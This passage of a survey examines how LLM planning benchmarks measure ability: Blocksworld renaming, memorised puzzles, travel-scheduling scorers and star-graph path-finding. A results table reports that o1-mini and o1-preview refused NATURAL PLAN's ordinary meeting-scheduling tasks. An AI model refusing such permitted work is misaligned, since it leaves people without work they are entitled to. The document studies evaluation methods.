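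In the interleaved family, that procedure is not optimal. According to Bohnet and colleagues, a planner saves two actions per tower by putting the upper wanted block straight onto the new tower while clearing the way to the lower one. Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans typically use 25–35% more actions than the optimum, which Bohnet and colleagues interpret as a fallback to a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

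The published plan lengths suggest that the model fell back on taking every tower completely apart and then stacking the wanted blocks. With N towers of average height h and 2N wanted blocks, this takes 2N(h − 1) + 2(2N − 1) actions. The model's plan for eight towers had 110 actions, which gives h = 6. For all thirteen valid plans that were longer than optimal, the implied average height is between 5.7 and 7.0, and the real towers were five to eight blocks high. Putting the upper wanted blocks on the table and digging no further than necessary would have taken only 98 actions with eight towers. The lengths therefore fit taking every tower apart well, though other wasteful plans could be equally long. The prompt printed in the paper specifies a correct plan but does not mention length, so the model may have had no reason to look for a shorter one.

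Bohnet and colleagues think that the model was also reasoning about the structure of the tasks. The prompt lists which block is on which in shuffled order, so the model had to reconstruct the towers before it could work out how to reach the wanted blocks. Summaries of its reasoning show it tracing the blocks above each wanted block one by one. It still solved many tasks after the researchers rewrote them as abstract graph operations that didn't mention blocks or towers. Two of its optimal interleaved plans were for large tasks, one with 72 towers and 144 wanted blocks, so it did not always use the wasteful method.

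The length of the reasoning is consistent with both readings. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per step of the optimal plan, whether the plan was short or long. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was simulating the task step by step. But a system writing out a fixed procedure would also use a steady number of tokens per step, while one that compared alternatives would probably need more per step as the alternatives multiplied. Bohnet and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out "just repetitive pattern application".

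The two readings are compatible. Reconstructing dozens of towers from scrambled facts and tracking them over hundreds of actions is real reasoning about structure, and a model can do it while following a fixed procedure. The experiment offers little evidence about looking ahead, because the researchers placed the wanted blocks so that a formula would give the optimal cost. The models therefore didn't have to choose which blocks to set aside when many deadlocks overlap, which is what makes Blocksworld hard in general.

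## Familiar names and remembered tasks

To follow the two-stage procedure for Blocksworld, a system has to know what each action does and when the rules allow it. The ordinary action names suggest much of this. For example, picking up a block takes it off the table, and a block is hard to lift from under another one. Language models train on many descriptions of people picking things up and putting them down, so a model may continue such a description plausibly, and often correctly, without applying the rules in the prompt.

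A model can also repeat a solution from its training data instead of reasoning. If a new task only resembles a famous one, the model may repeat a solution that no longer fits. Researchers test how much the names help by rewording a task without changing it, and how much memory helps by changing the task but keeping most of the words.

### Changing the names

Obfuscation renames the objects, actions and facts in a task but keeps its logical structure. As Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues recount in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Drew McDermott introduced renamed tasks into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular task types. Conventional planning programs treat names as arbitrary labels, so renaming does not affect them. *PlanBench* uses renaming to test language models. Its renamed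 block tasks, known as Mystery Blocksworld, come in one version with misleading words and another with random strings.

With misleading words, the action of picking up a block x changes as follows:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x |
| Must be true before | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding x | pain x |
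| Becomes false | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |

The same substitutions apply to the rules, the starting state, the goal and any solved example in the prompt. The model writes its plan in the new names, and a program translates it back for the validator.

Suppose that block b is on block c and the goal is to have c on b. In the renamed task, "b craves c", "planet c", "province b" and "harmony" are true at the start, and the goal is "c craves b". A reader who has no idea that the task is about blocks can solve it by working backwards:

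- Only "overcome c from b" makes "c craves b" true. It needs "province b", which is already true, and "pain c".
- "Attack c" makes "pain c" true, but it needs "province c", which is false.
- "Feast b from c" makes "province c" true. It also cancels "province b" and "harmony", but "succumb b" restores both.

The plan is therefore to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In ordinary terms, this means unstacking b from c, putting b down, picking up c and stacking c on b. Most people would see the solution to the ordinary version immediately, but solving the renamed one requires tracking which conditions each action depends on and which it cancels.

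### GPT-4 in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Without a solved example, it produced valid plans for 210 tasks with the ordinary names, one when misleading words replaced those names, and none when random strings did. With one solved example, the counts were 206, 26 and 12. An example that spelled out the state before and after every action raised the misleading-word count to only 54 (9%). They concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should work regardless of the names.

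GPT-4's plans for the renamed tasks were far from correct. LPG, a program that repairs faulty plans, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans for ordinary Blocksworld, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. With GPT-4's plans for the misleading-word version, it needed 16.1 steps, slightly more than with an empty plan. Detailed feedback helped little on renamed tasks. When the validator pointed out the errors and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times, it solved 41 of 50 ordinary tasks it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 renamed ones.

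Another result in *PlanBench* suggests that GPT-4 relied on the wording of the tasks. It wrote valid plans for 34% of ordinary tasks but correctly predicted the outcome of a given sequence of actions only 32% of the time. A system that plans by working out the effect of each step should do better at prediction than at planning, though the two tests used different action sequences.

The prompts behind the scores of 210 and one differed in more than the names they used, however. The ordinary prompt explained the rules in sentences such as "I can only put down a block that I am holding", while the renamed prompt listed the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran both versions in PDDL, which removes this difference. GPT-4 then solved 106 tasks with ordinary names and 3 with misleading ones, so the names themselves mattered a great deal. But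 switching from English to PDDL had already roughly halved the ordinary score, from 210 to 106, with the same tasks and equally meaningful names, so the way a task is written evidently has a large effect too.

Familiar names were also not enough for success. GPT-4 solved only 15 of 200 ordinary Logistics tasks, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

### Frontier models in 2025

By 2025, renaming lowered models' scores much less than it had before. Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight task types from the 2023 planning competition, with 45 newly generated tasks of each type. Every model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt included the task in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other task types. For comparison, the conventional planning program LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In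 the renamed version, random strings replaced all the names.

The table gives the number of tasks solved under the standard names, then the number under random strings. LAMA's results are the same for both.

| Task type | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 19 → 3 | 21 → 28 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 33 → 28 | 38 → 25 | 38 → 33 |
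| Floortile (painting tiles) | 10 | 5 → 0 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 27 → 14 | 23 → 9 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 9 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 10 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 → 34 | 30 → 39 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 16 → 9 | 22 → 27 | 27 → 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 157 → 93 | 155 → 146 | 205 → 152 |

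With the standard names, GPT-5 did as well as LAMA overall. After renaming, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks and DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer, and both did worse on every task type. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the models still depend on the meaning of names but that their symbolic reasoning may have improved. The tasks were also much larger than those given to GPT-4. Bohnet and colleagues credit the models with a 1,194-step Blocksworld plan, but in the original results that plan was LAMA's longest. The models did produce several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

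Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only 6% overall, but it solved 32 fewer tasks across four types and 23 more across the other four. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since it attempted each task only once. Still, removing the familiar names raised its Spanner score from 30 to 39, which should not have happened if the names only helped. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, so it may have checked its plans more carefully instead of guessing from familiar words.

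In Childsnack and Spanner, all three models beat LAMA even after renaming, so their lead there cannot be due to familiar names. It could still be due to a fixed procedure, which would work equally well under any names.

### Separating the names from the difficulty

Debnath and colleagues distinguish a task's structural complexity, which they measure by the length of the shortest plan, from the interpretability of its names, or how easily a model can attach a meaning to them. In an experiment reported in October 2026, they varied only the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks, replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the tasks, respectively. The shortest plans stayed the same, so structural complexity cannot explain the decline.

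They also found that h_add, a formula that ignores names, can estimate structural complexity well. It adds up the estimated number of actions needed to achieve each part of the goal, assuming that no action undoes anything. Its ranking of tasks correlated with the ranking by shortest plan length at 0.89 in Blocksworld and 0.92 in Mystery Blocksworld (1 would be perfect agreement). The two sources of difficulty can therefore be separated in practice by estimating how hard a task is without reading its names, and then measuring how much the names change a model's score.

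The size of the effect is uncertain. With only 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are 52% to 80% for no renaming and 26% to 55% for full renaming. The model is about two years old and was limited to 2,048 tokens per answer. As the renaming increased, more of its answers contained malformed or illegal actions, and the scorer failed plans for miscopied names as well as for impossible moves. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to interpretability, which is fair only if the term also covers trouble with copying strange names.

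Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on the same tasks under both ordinary and new names. The nearest evidence is that Gemini 3 Pro still solved many of Bohnet and colleagues' block tasks when they were presented as abstract graph operations. Mystery Blocksworld is still in use. *AlgoPilot* (November 2026) includes a version whose action names include "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", and describes the renaming as preventing direct recognition of the task type. Those names have been public for several years, so they may no longer prevent it.

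### Tasks and solutions in the training data

Solutions to many standard planning tasks are available online, as Katz and colleagues point out, and some benchmark makers have taken the tasks themselves from websites. One example is the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic on four numbers to make 24. Katz and colleagues also cite a 2025 contamination study that found leading models had memorised PDDL descriptions.

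A 2025 follow-up study by Katz and others used newly generated tasks from Countdown, a more general version of the Game of 24 that allows more numbers and other targets. Katz and colleagues describe the results as evidence that overlap between benchmarks and training data can substantially inflate planning scores, but they do not give a figure. The effect of memory is hard to isolate because larger Countdown tasks are also harder. According to *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses six-number tasks, the study's bound on the number of possible states is over 5,400 times larger for six numbers than for four. A model could therefore do worse on the larger tasks even if it had never memorised a Game of 24 solution.

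New four-number tasks would be a fairer comparison, but hardly any exist. If the numbers run from 1 to 13, as in the usual card version, there are only 1,820 different sets of four, and a website can list the answers to all the solvable ones. Six-number Countdown, by contrast, has about 12 million solvable tasks.

Small Blocksworld tasks have the same problem. Katz and colleagues warn that a generator can produce tasks that differ only in the names of objects or the order of the facts. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, which gives 73 × 72 = 5,256 pairs of different starting and goal arrangements. If pairs that differ only in the blocks' names count as the same task, only 223 remain. A newly generated four-block task is therefore probably an old one with its blocks renamed.

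Contamination can also happen without leaked answers. Bean and colleagues note that when a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the methods that raise its score and drop the rest. The surviving methods gradually become specialised to its tasks.

### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

Altered versions of famous puzzles give more direct evidence of memory, because a model that recalls the famous answer will often get the altered puzzle wrong. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers and changed each one only as much as needed to make the answer obvious.

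In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons ended up one colour, the counts of the other two colours would both be zero, so the difference between those counts must have been a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

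The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but by going through the original puzzle's argument about remainders and finding no contradiction, without ever mentioning the simple pairing.

GPT-4o solved 75% of the famous puzzles and 20% of the altered versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94% to 63%, and OpenAI o3's from 88% to 74%. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 answers to altered puzzles, 20 were wrong and gave a solution nearly identical to that of the original puzzle.

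A low score on the altered puzzles could also mean that the models cannot do the simple reasoning. To check this, Malek and colleagues had models rewrite 64 of the altered puzzles in a different setting and then verified the results themselves. The chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, with the same logic and an equally obvious answer. The rewritten puzzles no longer resembled the famous ones, and all nine models tested did better on them. Five of the nine are shown here, with scores for the same 64 puzzles:

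| Model | Famous puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The models could therefore solve some of the puzzles they had failed, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle had misled them. Memory doesn't explain every failure, since o1 still got 41% of the puzzles wrong in the new setting. For o3, the difference between the last two columns is only about three puzzles. Most of the puzzles also test logic rather than planning, so the results show that a remembered solution can displace reasoning, but not how often this happens in planning benchmarks.

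### What a drop after renaming can mean

If a model does worse after renaming, either the old names helped it or the new ones hinder it. Neither implies that the model cannot plan. Katz and colleagues object that mystery tasks may not reliably test a language model's planning, because uninformative or misleading names may confuse it.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. The researchers gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B 300 four-block tasks. It solved 96% with ordinary names and 35% with one set of misleading words. Across 15 sets of substitute words, scores ranged from 5% to 47%, although the logic was identical. The model did worst with words that formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better with words unrelated to one another. A single Mystery Blocksworld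 score therefore depends heavily on which words the benchmark makers chose.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also added random noise to the early stages of QwQ-32B's processing of the new words. This improved its accuracy, probably because the noise weakened the words' everyday meanings. The researchers then recorded how the model represented each action late in its successful attempts, averaged these representations over the different sets of names, and inserted the averages early in new attempts. This helped more than noise did. It seems that the model gradually learned what each action does regardless of its name, and that having to learn this first was part of its difficulty.

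Models also need tokens to learn the new names. QwQ-32B's successful answers to renamed tasks typically ran to 15,000–20,000 tokens, far above the 2,048 that Debnath and colleagues allowed Qwen 2.5-72B. A researcher can test whether a token limit is lowering a score by raising the limit and seeing whether the score recovers.

Long random names may also be hard to copy. Comparing them with single letters isolates this problem, because neither has an everyday meaning. Malek and colleagues compared the two in a test on negating logical formulas. On the most deeply nested formulas, o1 scored 75% with letters and 62% with random 20-character strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both. Copying long names thus seems to be harder for some models than for others, so short neutral names are safer for a planning test.

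A glossary in the prompt, explaining for example that "attack" means "pick up", can test whether lost knowledge caused the drop in score. The model still has to read and write the strange names, but it can again use knowledge about handling objects, so a recovery would mean that the missing meaning had caused the drop. Questions about which actions a state allows, and what each would change, can then show whether the model can apply the renamed rules. A model that gets these wrong has failed before planning begins. The case for a planning failure is much stronger if the model gets them right, has short neutral names and enough space to reason, and still cannot put the actions in order.

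Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people an ordinary Blocksworld task, and 39 produced a valid plan. Without a comparable figure for the renamed version, we can't tell how much people's success rate would fall compared with GPT-4's.

Success after renaming is also ambiguous, because a model may still recognise the original task. When the new names were random strings, QwQ-32B recognised the task as Blocksworld, translated the names back and answered in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have recognised Blocksworld in the 28 renamed tasks it solved, but a researcher would have to look for signs of this in its written reasoning.

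None of these controls can show whether a model used familiar names legitimately. Knowing what "pick up" means is useful, and a warehouse robot's instructions will normally have sensible names. This knowledge becomes a shortcut only when it replaces the stated rules. A conflict instance can test for this by keeping the ordinary names and adding an unusual rule, for example that red blocks may never touch the table. A model that relies on the usual meaning of the words instead of the stated rules will still put a red block on the table.

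## Travel and scheduling benchmarks: what the scorer accepts

A rule about red blocks works as a test only if the scorer enforces it. Validators for block tasks accept any plan that obeys the rules, but some benchmarks written in everyday English accept only one plan even when several are valid. The two best-known travel benchmarks, NATURAL PLAN and TravelPlanner (both from 2024), score plans very differently.

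### A short trip from NATURAL PLAN

Zheng and colleagues built NATURAL PLAN from 1,600 problems about planning a trip, 1,000 about planning a day of meetings with friends and 1,000 about calendar scheduling. The prompt contains all the information a model needs, including flight connections from Google Flights and driving times from Google Maps.

In one of the shortest trips, a traveller has eight days for three cities and takes only direct flights. They want three days in Dubrovnik, four in Berlin and three in Munich, and must attend a conference in Berlin from day 1 to day 4. The prompt lists two connections, "Munich and Dubrovnik" and "Berlin and Munich". The answer is Berlin on days 1–4, Munich on days 4–6 and Dubrovnik on days 6–8.

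Munich must come second because it is the only city with flights to both of the others, and Berlin must come first because of the conference. The stays add up to ten days in an eight-day trip because each flight day counts towards two cities. In general, a trip to N cities is N − 1 days shorter than the sum of its stays.

The largest trips have ten cities. Zheng and colleagues added constraints, such as dates for meeting a friend, aiming to leave exactly one valid itinerary, which they used as the reference answer. A program extracts the day, origin and destination of every flight from the model's plan, and the plan passes only if all of them match the reference. This method is simple and works well if the reference is the only valid answer.

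### The least reasoning that passes

A calendar task asks for a half-hour or one-hour slot when everyone is free, for either two to seven people on one day or two people over up to five days. A half-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00 can start at 16 times on the hour or half-hour, so a five-day week has 80 possible slots. Whether a slot works does not depend on the others, so a system can remove the busy slots and take the first that remains. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, ran two programs that search this way, and both returned the published answer on 934 of the 1,000 tasks. A system therefore has to read the constraints accurately to score 93.4%, but it does not have to look ahead.

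In a meeting task, a visitor to San Francisco tries to see as many friends as possible, each of whom is in one place for a limited time. In one example, the visitor can see John in the morning and either Joseph or Andrew in the late afternoon. Going to whichever friend is available next would work here, but it would fail if one long meeting used up the time for two short ones, so some tasks require comparing alternatives.

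Trips have stricter requirements than the nine-city example, where any order that kept each region together was valid. Each city in a trip needs a direct flight from the one before it, and the order also has to fit the dates, because the dates of each stay depend on the lengths of all the earlier ones. If the traveller starts in Munich, for instance, Berlin moves to days 3–6 and they miss half the conference.

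The wording of the prompts, however, offers an easier way to find that order. Hou and Tang point out that NATURAL PLAN writes every two-way connection with the earlier city of the reference itinerary first. A program could therefore order the cities as follows:

1. Find the city that never comes second in a pair (Berlin, in the short trip).
2. Make it the next stop and cross out its pairs.
3. Repeat with the remaining cities, which gives Munich and then Dubrovnik.

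This works for any number of cities if all the flights run both ways. Each city in the reference except the first has a direct flight from the city before it, so it comes second in at least that pair. The first city never comes second, because no city precedes it. Adding up the stays then gives the dates, and the program doesn't need the conference information. Some prompts also list one-way flights, which could run against the reference order and cause the program to make errors.

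Nobody seems to have scored such a program, but there is evidence that the cue affects language models. Hou and Tang altered 48 trips so that each had between two and six valid itineraries. Three models gave the reference itinerary 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the prompt kept the original order within each pair than when it randomised the order. On the original tasks, the cue could help a model find the only valid answer, but its effect on scores there is unknown.

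### Scores on the three tasks

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested five models on the three tasks. None reached 50% on any task, and all scored below 5% on ten-city trips. OpenAI's first reasoning models then did much better on calendars but not on trips. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-mini solved 94% of the calendar tasks, while o1-preview solved 4% of the trips.

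Removing busy slots seems easier than ordering a trip, but the gap in scores exaggerates the difference. The scores come from two different models, and all 200 trips had ten cities, the largest size.

The latest scores come from a revised version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

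| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.9% | 39.1% | 34.8% |
| o1-mini | 94% | Refused | 1% (ten cities) |
| o1-preview | Not tested | Refused | 4% (ten cities) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. They are averages of three runs on 50 problems per task, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the reference.

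GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on meetings but were 93 points apart on trips. The scoring of travel days is probably an important cause. A difference in planning ability may contribute, since GPT-5.4 also did worse on *PlanBench*'s Logistics tasks (49.3% against 96.8%). Noise in the judging cannot explain the gap, because when GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the trip score varied by two points, though the meeting score varied by twelve.

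### Valid answers that fail

La Malfa and colleagues inspected the trip tasks by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only towards the city of departure. On the short trip, this gives Berlin on days 1–4, Munich on days 5–7 and Dubrovnik on days 8–10. This is a natural way to count, but the scorer rejects the plan.

The trip prompts do not state that a flight day counts as a day in both cities. In Zheng and colleagues' standard set-up, models have to infer this rule from five solved examples. Hou and Tang found that no model produced a valid itinerary from the prompts as written. When they stated every rule the scorer enforces, 89% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were valid. Their altered trips had several valid itineraries, which probably helped too, but much of the difficulty evidently came from unstated rules.

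Even solved examples may not be enough to teach a model what the scorer accepts. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a correct plan for a 14-day trip and asked them to fix any errors. GPT-4 flagged the stays as adding up to more than 14 days, Gemini flagged them as overlapping on a flight day, and both replaced the correct plan with a wrong one.

However, the other way of counting turns the eight-day trip into a ten-day one, so a model could catch the mistake by checking its plan against the stated length. It could then infer from the two extra days that each of the two flight days must count twice. A trip may therefore fail partly because the model did not check its total, even if it ordered the cities correctly.

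La Malfa and colleagues also found calendar tasks with several valid answers, only one of which the benchmark accepts. An example that Zheng and colleagues print in full has this problem. The task is to schedule a half-hour meeting between Harold and Patrick from 9:00 to 17:00. Harold is free all day, and Patrick is busy at 9:00–9:30, 10:30–12:00, 12:30–13:30, 14:00–14:30 and 15:00–16:30. The meeting could start at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 or 16:30, but the reference answer is 9:30. The prompt does not ask for the earliest time, so a model that answers 14:30 is marked wrong despite solving the task.

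Similarly, the reference plan in the San Francisco example includes meeting John and Joseph, but a plan to meet John and Andrew would also include two friends. A strict comparison with the reference would mark this equally good plan wrong.

### Habits that match the reference

A scorer that accepts only one of six valid times penalises some models more than others. On Harold and Patrick's task, a model that picks a valid time at random passes one time in six, while a model that always picks the earliest passes every time, even though it is no better at finding free slots.

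Hou and Tang's experiments suggest that most models habitually favour particular solutions. They gave six open models puzzles with several solutions, accepted any of them, and repeated each request 32 times. All six models chose one solution far more often than they would have by picking at random, and different models often favoured the same one.

The favourite tended to be the solution that an ordered search reaches first. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must each take a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Ben cannot do Wednesday. A search that goes through the names in order gives Ann Monday, Ben Tuesday and Cara Wednesday, while one that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Ben Monday and Ann Tuesday instead.

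Hou and Tang compared these two kinds of search on new puzzles, with each search's predictions fixed in advance. Where the predictions differed, the models' answers matched the fewest-options search 26 to 45 percentage points more often. The models could usually produce the neglected solutions when an extra clue ruled out the others, so the neglect reflected a preference rather than an inability. Hou and Tang use the search to predict answers and do not claim that the models carry it out internally.

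The order that models favour depends on the task. On 72 calendar tasks without a request for the earliest time, five of the six models chose the earliest valid time 19 to 54 percentage points more often than chance. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, chose it less often than chance. On trip tasks, the fewest-options search did not predict which answers the models favoured, but the order within the flight pairs influenced their choices.

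If the benchmark's makers also found their reference answers by searching each day from the morning onwards, models with the same habit would score higher on ambiguous tasks than equally able models without it. The reference answer for Harold and Patrick is consistent with such a search, as are the 934 published answers that an earliest-first program reproduces. But the effect on published scores is an inference, because Hou and Tang measured the habit on tasks they had altered. The size of the effect would depend on how many of the original calendar tasks are ambiguous.

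A scorer that accepts only plans matching a valid reference never credits an invalid plan, but it does reject valid plans that differ from the reference. A model that habitually chooses the same plan as the reference can avoid this penalty while other models lose marks. This can distort rankings, but it cannot push a score above the true share of valid plans. A score can exceed that share only if the reference is wrong or a judge accepts a wrong answer, which is a real possibility when the judge is another language model.

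### TravelPlanner's all-or-nothing rule

TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has no reference answer that a plan must match. The task is to plan three to seven days of travel, with transport, meals, attractions and lodging, and the scorer accepts any plan that satisfies two kinds of rules:

- Commonsense constraints apply whether or not the traveller mentions them. For example, the plan must use only places in the database, leave no essential item blank, follow a sensible route, avoid repeating restaurants and attractions, and respect a lodging's minimum stay.
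- Hard constraints come from the request. They include the budget, the type of room, house rules such as whether pets are allowed, preferred cuisines, and any refusal to fly or drive.

A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint of both kinds. If a model satisfies each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of its plans (0.9¹⁰) would pass. The rule is reasonable because a traveller cannot use a plan with no room for the last night, but a low score may come from scattered small mistakes.

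In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam and colleagues gave models all the relevant travel information for 180 TravelPlanner tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the previous best, had passed 4.4%, and o1-preview passed 10%. When a program checked o1-preview's plans and returned feedback for up to ten rounds, the pass rate rose to 65%, so the model could repair most of its failed plans with feedback. On NATURAL PLAN's ten-city trips, four rounds of feedback raised o1-preview's score only from 4% to 15.5%, though the researchers stopped early because of the cost.

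*WorldTravel* (2026), a newer benchmark from ByteDance and Humanlaya Data, describes TravelPlanner's parts as "greedy-solvable", meaning a program can make the best choice for each part without considering the rest. This seems right for much of a TravelPlanner trip. A program can discard the hotels that break a rule and take the cheapest of the rest, then do the same for meals. If the choices affect one another only through the budget, taking the cheapest acceptable option for each part gives the cheapest complete plan, so this method finds a valid plan whenever one exists.

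Some choices interact. A plan fails if the traveler both flies and drives their own car, and on longer trips the choice of cities affects which flights and hotels are available. A greedy program would need extra rules for these cases, and its score would show how many tasks require more than picking cheap items one at a time.

The score also depends on a step unrelated to planning. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 Turbo first converts each free-form plan into a fixed format for the checking program. This conversion can make a valid plan fail by dropping a hotel, or let an invalid one pass by correcting a mistake.

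### Routes, refusals and tight timetables

Newer benchmarks test abilities that a simple filter lacks. *ItinBench*, which found that models group nearby Philadelphia attractions poorly, checks each plan against the traveller's preferences and measures its route length separately. Wang and colleagues also scored a simple program that filters places by preference, then repeatedly goes to the nearest one left. It passed the validity checks on every task, while the best language model passed them on 66.7%, even when given a list of places already filtered to match the request. Many of the models' failures came from recommending places outside the supplied data. The validity checks therefore test careful selection from a list, and models failed them without having to do any difficult planning.

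The route measure is harder to satisfy, but the simple program does fairly well on it too. Its routes for whole trips were 9.2% longer than the shortest ones. When given the full dataset and asked for a short route, o1 produced routes that were 9.1% longer, and GPT-4o produced routes that were 28.5% longer. A route as good as o1's therefore doesn't show that a model did more than go to the nearest place each time.

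Of the 800 tasks in *TREK*, 267 have no solution. In 89 of these a named place doesn't exist, in 89 a required flight doesn't exist, and in 89 the budget is too low. If any refusal counted, an agent could pass a third of the benchmark by refusing everything. Qi and colleagues therefore give credit only for a refusal that gives the right reason, and report scores on possible and impossible tasks separately.

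OpenAI's GPT-5.6 handled 97.0% of the impossible requests correctly but produced fully acceptable plans for only 46.2% of the possible ones. A combined score would have been about 63%. Recognising an impossible request often takes little planning, because a single failed search can reveal a missing hotel or flight. An agent that always answered that the budget made the request impossible would be right on 89 of the 267 tasks, or 33.3%. Two of the fifteen agents tested, Nova-2-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, scored lower.

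The 46.2% is also a poor measure of planning ability on its own, because most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the traveller had not stated. *TREK* assigns required facilities to types of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, and GPT-5.6 missed at least one of these needs on 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its plans fitted opening hours and travel times on 86.3% of tasks. The scorer accepts any plan that passes its fixed rules, rather than requiring a match with a single reference answer, but it rejects a workable timetable that lacks a required facility, even if the traveller never asked for it.

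*WorldTravel* focuses on timetables in which one choice limits the next. In one example, a day in Paris includes a 10:00 entry to the Louvre, a gallery that closes at 13:00 and a train at 15:20. A late lunch can make the rest of the day impossible. The benchmark has 150 tasks in five European cities, with an average of more than 15 constraints per task. It blocks time slots and limits tickets, often until only one itinerary remains valid. Taking the first acceptable slot for each activity is therefore risky, because it may use up the only time available for another.

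The best model, GPT-5.2, produced feasible itineraries for 32.67% of tasks when it received the details as text, and for 19.33% when it read them from images of web pages. People scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. Scores fell as the number of constraints grew, with a sharp drop at around ten.

Part of that decline would occur even if the constraints were unrelated, because each extra one is another chance to fail. But GPT-5.2's mistakes do not look independent. It broke about 22% of the timing constraints in the text version. If those failures had been spread at random over ten constraints per task, only about 8% of its itineraries would have been feasible. The actual share was four times as high, so the failures were concentrated in certain itineraries. This would happen if one bad choice upsets several later ones, but it could also happen if some tasks are much harder than others.

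## Path-finding tasks and a shortcut learned in training

A poor early choice in a *WorldTravel* timetable can spoil the rest of the day, but the tasks differ from one another in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether a model failed for lack of foresight. To isolate foresight, researchers often use a much simpler task in which every problem has the same shape and only one choice requires looking ahead.

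The task is to find a path through a star graph. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In a star graph, several branches of equal length leave one start node and never meet again. The model receives the edges in random order, the start node, and a target node at the end of one branch, and must give the path from start to target.

Suppose the start is node 5, the target is node 4, and the prompt lists these edges:

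2→6, 5→1, 9→4, 8→2, 5→8, 1→9

The two branches are 5→8→2→6 and 5→1→9→4, so the answer is 5, 1, 9, 4. Only the first step involves a choice, because a single edge leads on from every later node. Nothing near the start distinguishes node 1 from node 8, so a solver has to look to the end of a branch. The easiest method is to work backwards from the target: 9 leads to 4, 1 leads to 9, and 5 leads to 1. Picking one of the k branches at random and following it succeeds with probability 1/k, which is 1/2 here.

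### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task to show how ordinary training can teach a model a shortcut. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. At each point in an answer, the training procedure shows it the correct answer so far, whatever the model itself would have written. In the example, learning goes wrong in five steps:

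1. To predict node 9, the model sees "5, 1". It only has to find the edge that starts at 1 and copy the other end. The same rule gives node 4.
2. The model learns this rule quickly. The later nodes then have nothing more to teach it, although together they spell out the path it should have traced backwards.
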